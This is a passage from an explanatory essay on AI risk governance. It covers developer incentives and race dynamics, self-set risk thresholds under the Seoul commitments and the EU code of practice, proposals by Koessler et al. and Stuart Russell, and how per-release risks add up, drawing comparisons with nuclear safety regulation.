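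Incentives are a further problem, because a company can accept the pooled estimate completely and still expect to profit from going ahead if it would bear only part of the loss. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion but cost the company only the $500 billion it is worth. At a 1.36% chance of catastrophe, the company's expected loss is $6.8 billion, which is less than it would earn. The expected loss to the world is $136 billion.

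A developer may also expect a rival to take the step anyway. If so, it would lose its market by holding back and do little to reduce the danger. Each developer could reason this way, and all three might proceed even though each would prefer that nobody did. A joint estimate can't solve this unless each developer has some assurance that the others will comply, and a developer outside the agreement could ignore the estimate. Nuclear plant owners don't face this problem because none of them can operate without a licence.

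The estimate would still make it harder to justify going ahead. Before the pooled estimate, Developer 1 could honestly say that its own figure was below the limit. If it had helped choose the evaluators and the limit, it would now have to explain publicly which of these it rejected.

### What limits have people proposed for AI?

The 0.5% in the example is invented. Most official schemes let AI companies choose the limit, which is like letting a nuclear plant's owner choose its performance target. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set their own thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise asks the developers who sign it to define and justify their own criteria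 for accepting a risk.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered whether companies should set limits on risk directly, for example by limiting how much an AI system may increase the probability of a certain amount of damage. They found this more principled than limiting capabilities but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk.

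The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the risk of human extinction from AI to about 1 in 100 million a year. This is a thousand times lower than the frequency at which the NRC allows nuclear components to start deforming, which is reasonable for a far worse event. But no panel of experts could show that a developer had met this limit. If one model implied a 10% chance of extinction in a year, giving that model a weight of 1 in 10 million in the pooled estimate would be enough to reach the limit, and nobody can defend a weight that small by judgement. A developer would need something closer to a proof that the system could not cause extinction.

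The NRC's target is a frequency per year, so the risk adds up predictably over a plant's life. A limit of 0.5% per step does not cap the total risk, because developers could take any number of steps. Ten steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of catastrophe, would carry a total risk of 4.9%, and a hundred would carry 39%. To cap the total, an authority would have to set a risk budget for the whole industry and decide how much of it each developer could use.
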